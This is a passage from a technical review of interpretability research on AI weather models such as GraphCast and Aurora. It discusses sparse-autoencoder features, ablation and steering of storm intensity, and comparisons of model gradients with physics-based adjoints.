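A heatmap specifies none of these, not even which change its scores are supposed to predict. The masking test on Aurora changed the input and measured the effect, but it covered only one storm and used scattered random pixels as its control.

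Researchers also have to specify whether they are claiming that the signal is necessary or sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary if the behaviour disappears when someone removes it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity. Activation patching can test sufficiency if researchers copy the activation from a run that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that people often describe a successful patch as finding "the mechanism", although it shows only that changing the component is one way to shift the output. The component may not be what produced the output when no one intervened.

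Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks' internal components. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its results would support a causal claim. The ten were hand-picked, but two human coders found the same general pattern when they checked 30 papers. Lin and Liu want researchers to name their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

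Controls can overturn a result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies how models explain their own decisions when a cue has influenced them. The researchers found internal structure related to the cue, but in all three of the main models, every apparent sign that the models made causal use of that structure failed its control. A later extension found one positive result, on one measure in one model, but the interventions were unequal in size, which weakened the causal interpretation.

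### Features inside GraphCast

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, represents the atmosphere internally as a mesh of 40,962 nodes with 512 numbers at each node. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features. They are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers because each feature tends to be active in fewer kinds of situation.

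MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this technique to the eighth of GraphCast's 16 internal layers. One feature tracks Arctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. They call this only a correlation. They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, and that autoencoder's features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so a cycle alone is not evidence that GraphCast has learned anything.

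Another feature tracks tropical cyclones. As a detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. (F1 accounts for both missed storms and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) MacMillan and Ouellette then multiplied the feature's activation by $1 + \gamma$ at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, using seven values of $\gamma$ from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values of $\gamma$ produced a stronger storm, and at 0.5 the storm kept intensifying until it reached an unphysical strength.

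For the other values, they checked whether the altered storms still obeyed the physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pressure force pulling air inward roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the speed of the wind around it, $g$ is gravity and $f$ depends on latitude. At 50 km from the eye, raising a wind of 40 metres per second by 10% requires the surface to be about 20% steeper. An intervention that only raised the winds would therefore violate the balance. For intermediate values of $\gamma$, the altered storms stayed in balance.

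This is impressive, but it may be due more to the rest of GraphCast than to the feature. Networks can compensate for internal changes, an effect called self-repair, and the layers after the eighth may turn almost any stronger storm into a balanced one. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open which explanation is right.

### An important feature without physical meaning

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to ask whether a feature has to represent something physical to matter. They rotated the weather around the globe by five angles. A feature that follows storms moves with them, but six features, which they call grid-locked, stayed attached to the same mesh nodes at every angle.

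They then set one of these features to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six starting dates in 2020 and measured the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard test of global forecasts. The error rose by 1.50 m, or 19%. Removing another feature with similar coverage, which fires in a fixed pattern over land, added almost no error.

So a feature can be causally important to the forecast without corresponding to any recognisable atmospheric quantity. A researcher who kept only features that a meteorologist can name would miss this one. The 19% effect is not typical, though, because many other grid-locked features had smaller effects.

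The experiment doesn't show what the feature does. Because the feature fires at the same nodes in all weather, later layers have presumably adapted to it as they would to a bias. Setting it to zero could therefore make the model's output worse even if the feature carries no information about today's weather. The comparison with the land feature partly controls for this, since that feature's pattern is also fixed, but Gu and Last matched the two for coverage and mesh connections, not for the size of the activation they removed. Replacing the feature with its average value at each node would better test whether its variations matter.

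Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features may carry local signals to other regions. In a preliminary test, however, removing one hardly changed the effects of amplifying a vorticity feature.

### Weakening and strengthening storms

Their other experiments used features with physical labels. They compared where each feature fires with four atmospheric fields, including upward motion and low-level vorticity (the rotation of air near the surface), and labelled it by the field with the strongest association. They chose one convection feature and one vorticity feature, and changed each within 1,500 km of a storm's starting position:

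$$f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\,\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\, 0)$$

Here $f$ is the feature's activation and $f_{\text{normal}}$ is its usual level at that place and time of year when there is no storm. If $f$ is 5 and the normal level is 1, then $\alpha = 0$ resets it to 1 and $\alpha = 2$ raises it to 9. Gu and Last applied the change every six hours in 96-hour forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying tropical cyclones.

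Resetting the convection feature to normal removed a median of 2.5 hPa of the forecast fall in central pressure, and resetting the vorticity feature removed 3.0 hPa. For control features, the median was below 0.1 hPa. Before seeing any results, Gu and Last chose as controls features that fire about as often as the convection features across the globe.

But inside the storms, the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection features. If a control had exactly the same effect per unit of activation as the convection feature, resetting it would remove about 2% of 2.5 hPa, or 0.05 hPa, which is also below 0.1 hPa. The comparison therefore cannot show that the effect depends on what the convection feature represents. Gu and Last also tested random directions with the same magnitude as the intervention, but only for a group of three convection features. A stronger control would be a feature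 that is just as active inside storms but has an unrelated label.

GraphCast tends to forecast too little deepening in such storms, so Gu and Last also amplified the features to see whether this would correct the error. They measured the typical difference in minimum pressure from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. With the best $\alpha$ for each storm, amplifying the convection feature cut the error by a median of 51%. Finding that $\alpha$ requires knowing how the storm turned out. In a fairer test, they chose each storm's $\alpha$ using only the other six. The errors are in hPa:

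| Storm | Unmodified | Convection, best $\alpha$ in hindsight | Convection, $\alpha$ from other storms | Vorticity, $\alpha$ from other storms | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
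| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

(Unmodified errors in the vorticity runs differ from those shown by at most 0.3 hPa.)

The convection feature's advantage disappears in the fairer test, where its median error is 7.43 hPa against 6.40 for the unmodified forecast. It still reduces the error for five of the seven storms, but it quadruples the error for Haiyan and more than doubles it for Haishen. The effect varies because, in the dose-response curves, Haiyan's error is lowest at $\alpha = 1.25$ and rises steeply after that, whereas the errors for Michael, Goni and Wilma are still falling at 3, the largest value tested.

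The vorticity feature did much better. Forecast error fell fairly steadily as $\alpha$ rose, and choosing $\alpha$ for each storm using the other six improved all seven forecasts. This is good evidence that the feature can be used to control storm depth in GraphCast. The intervention was about as accurate as a simple statistical correction that adds the average pressure error of the other six storms and uses no information about GraphCast's internals. Unlike that correction, the intervention changes the whole forecast storm, not only the reported pressure.

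Lower error does not confirm the feature's label. All seven storms intensified rapidly, and GraphCast under-forecasts such storms, so anything that deepens them will reduce the error, up to a point. A feature for general storm strength would be associated with vorticity and pass the same test. Gu and Last say that their labels are statistical associations and do not establish that a feature represents the physical process. Testing the label would require a more specific prediction, for example that amplifying the convection feature increases rainfall before the pressure falls, while amplifying the vorticity feature strengthens the rotation first.

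### Steering a physics foundation model

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Fear and colleagues (2025), whose work Higgs and colleagues review, did this with a physics foundation model, a transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems. They contrasted the model's activations in different physical regimes, such as flows with and without vortices, to find a direction $v$ for each concept. While the model was running, they then changed its activations $h$ to

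$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ induced the behaviour, a negative one suppressed it, and zero did not change the output. The experiments covered vortices and flow speed in a simulated gas. The vortex direction also worked in the Gray–Scott model, which simulates two chemicals that react and diffuse.

Higgs and colleagues regard this as causal control rather than mere correlation, and they are right about the model's output. Adding the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction when it predicts an ordinary vortex.

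The transfer to chemistry is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. The Gray–Scott equations contain no flow, so nothing in them can carry the chemicals around a vortex. The model may have an abstract concept of rotation that applies to both systems, or the steering may push it into producing patterns that violate the equations. Substituting the steered output into the equations would help show which is happening, as the balance checks did for hurricanes. Higgs and colleagues caution that directions found in simple systems may not work in operational weather models, where more processes interact.

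### What an intervention can miss

An intervention can push activations to values that the model never produces on real data. This clearly happened in the runaway version of Ida, but a milder disturbance could be harder to notice because the output might still look plausible. Gu and Last checked for this by comparing the altered activation of Ida's cyclone feature with its activation on real weather. When they fed GraphCast the ERA5 weather at each step instead of its own forecasts, the feature's total activation was 85% higher than in the unmodified forecast. Doubling a group of three vorticity features raised it by 65%, so the intervention stayed within a realistic range by this measure. There is no such assurance for random directions of equal size, which is why Gu and Last also wanted real features as controls.

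Duplicate grid cells can hide one another's importance, and backup mechanisms can do the same for internal components. Consider a network whose output depends on two internal signals:

$$f(a, b) = a + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

When both signals are 1, the output is 1 and all of it comes from $a$, because the second term is zero. Removing $a$ switches the second term on, so the output is still 1. Removing $b$ alone changes nothing. The output drops to 0 only when both are removed. A large effect from a well-controlled ablation is therefore stronger evidence that a component matters than a small effect is that it doesn't.

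Mechanisms can also spread across many features, each with a small effect that depends on the others. Gu and Last suggest treating features as coordinates of the model's state, with effects that vary by situation. Their dose-response curves support this. Amplifying the same convection feature by the same factor had a helpful effect for Hurricane Ida, a harmful one for Typhoon Haishen and almost none for Hurricane Patricia.

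Even a perfect intervention establishes only what happens inside the model. To learn whether the model responds to changes as the atmosphere would, researchers need to compare its responses with those of another system given the same changes.

### Comparing gradients with a physical model

Some physics-based weather models provide such a reference through their adjoints, which compute the same kind of sensitivity as an AI model's gradient.

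*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in 2010. The forecast quantity was the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The two models highlighted the same filament of moisture, about 40 km wide, and shared an S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to wind off Portugal.

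Baño-Medina and colleagues then changed the initial conditions in the direction of the AI model's gradients, by amounts similar to typical measurement errors. The forecast winds strengthened, and reversing the sign of the changes weakened them by a similar amount. As a control, they moved the whole pattern of changes 20° west, into an area of low sensitivity, and the forecast hardly changed. The Aurora masking test lacked this kind of control. The experiment mainly confirms that the gradients describe the AI model correctly, as Baño-Medina and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call the result "somewhat expected".

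The AI model agreed only partly with the physical model. It was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. It depended heavily on geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces), and its surface pressure responded less than the physical model's did. The researchers compared the two models by eye, for one storm that was in the AI model's training data.

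GraphCast did worse in Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, which reported the overestimated sensitivity to moisture before Tian's 2026 paper. They first verified the derivatives. If $J$ is the matrix of the model's derivatives at $x$ and $p$ is some change to the input, then

$$\frac{\lVert F(x + \alpha p) - F(x)\rVert}{\lVert \alpha J p\rVert} \to 1$$

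as $\alpha$ shrinks, and GraphCast's derivatives passed. A second check, on the backward calculation, agreed to 15 digits.

They then changed the wind at one point in the core of a jet stream. In both GraphCast and the physical model MPAS-A, the effects spread downstream over six hours. But in GraphCast a strong disturbance also remained exactly where it began, even though air moving at 50 metres per second would travel over 1,000 km in that time. MPAS-A had no such signal. When they traced a temperature forecast back six hours, MPAS-A was sensitive to temperatures upstream, as expected, whereas GraphCast was sensitive only to the temperature at the same spot.

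These gradients accurately describe how GraphCast responds to a change in its inputs, but not how the atmosphere would respond. The error may be less severe for broader changes, which are more realistic than a change at a single grid point. The moisture result is less certain than the others because MPAS-A's adjoint leaves out convection and other processes too small for its grid. Moisture affects the atmosphere largely through those processes, so part of the tenfold difference could come from their absence in the adjoint.

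### What agreement between sensitivities proves

If two models' maps agree, the models respond similarly to small changes around one weather state. This is evidence against a crude shortcut, since a model that relied on an irrelevant pattern would probably have a different map. Agreement doesn't prove that the models work in the same way. For example, the functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ have the same value and gradient at $(1, 1)$, but doubling both inputs gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second. It also doesn't prove that the atmosphere responds as both models do. An AI model trained on ERA5 has learned partly from a physics-based model, so the two could share an error.

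Disagreement is ambiguous too when the models differ in resolution, variables or starting data. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, removed those differences with a simpler system. They simulated a two-dimensional fluid heated from below, trained four networks on the simulations, and computed reference sensitivities with the adjoint of the same simulator. The quantity explained was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. They measured the mismatch as

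$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat g - g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $\hat g$ is the network's sensitivity map and $g$ is the reference. The averages over 20 test simulations were roughly:

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mismatch $E$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

A map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have a mismatch of exactly 1. Three of the four networks did worse than that, although every network's average forecast error stayed below about 12% even after 100 steps. The second most accurate forecaster did no better on mismatch than the least accurate one. As in the Lorenz-63 study, forecast skill was a poor guide to whether a network had learned the right responses.

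Chen and colleagues also studied CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño, for which no matching adjoint exists. Its sensitivities were similar across 11 El Niño events, fitted the accepted account of how El Niño develops, and correctly predicted how its forecasts would change when the researchers altered the input. They call this consistency with known dynamics rather than direct validation. Their convection experiment justifies the caution, because each network's gradients correctly predicted its own response to altered inputs, even in the three networks whose sensitivities differed greatly from the fluid's.
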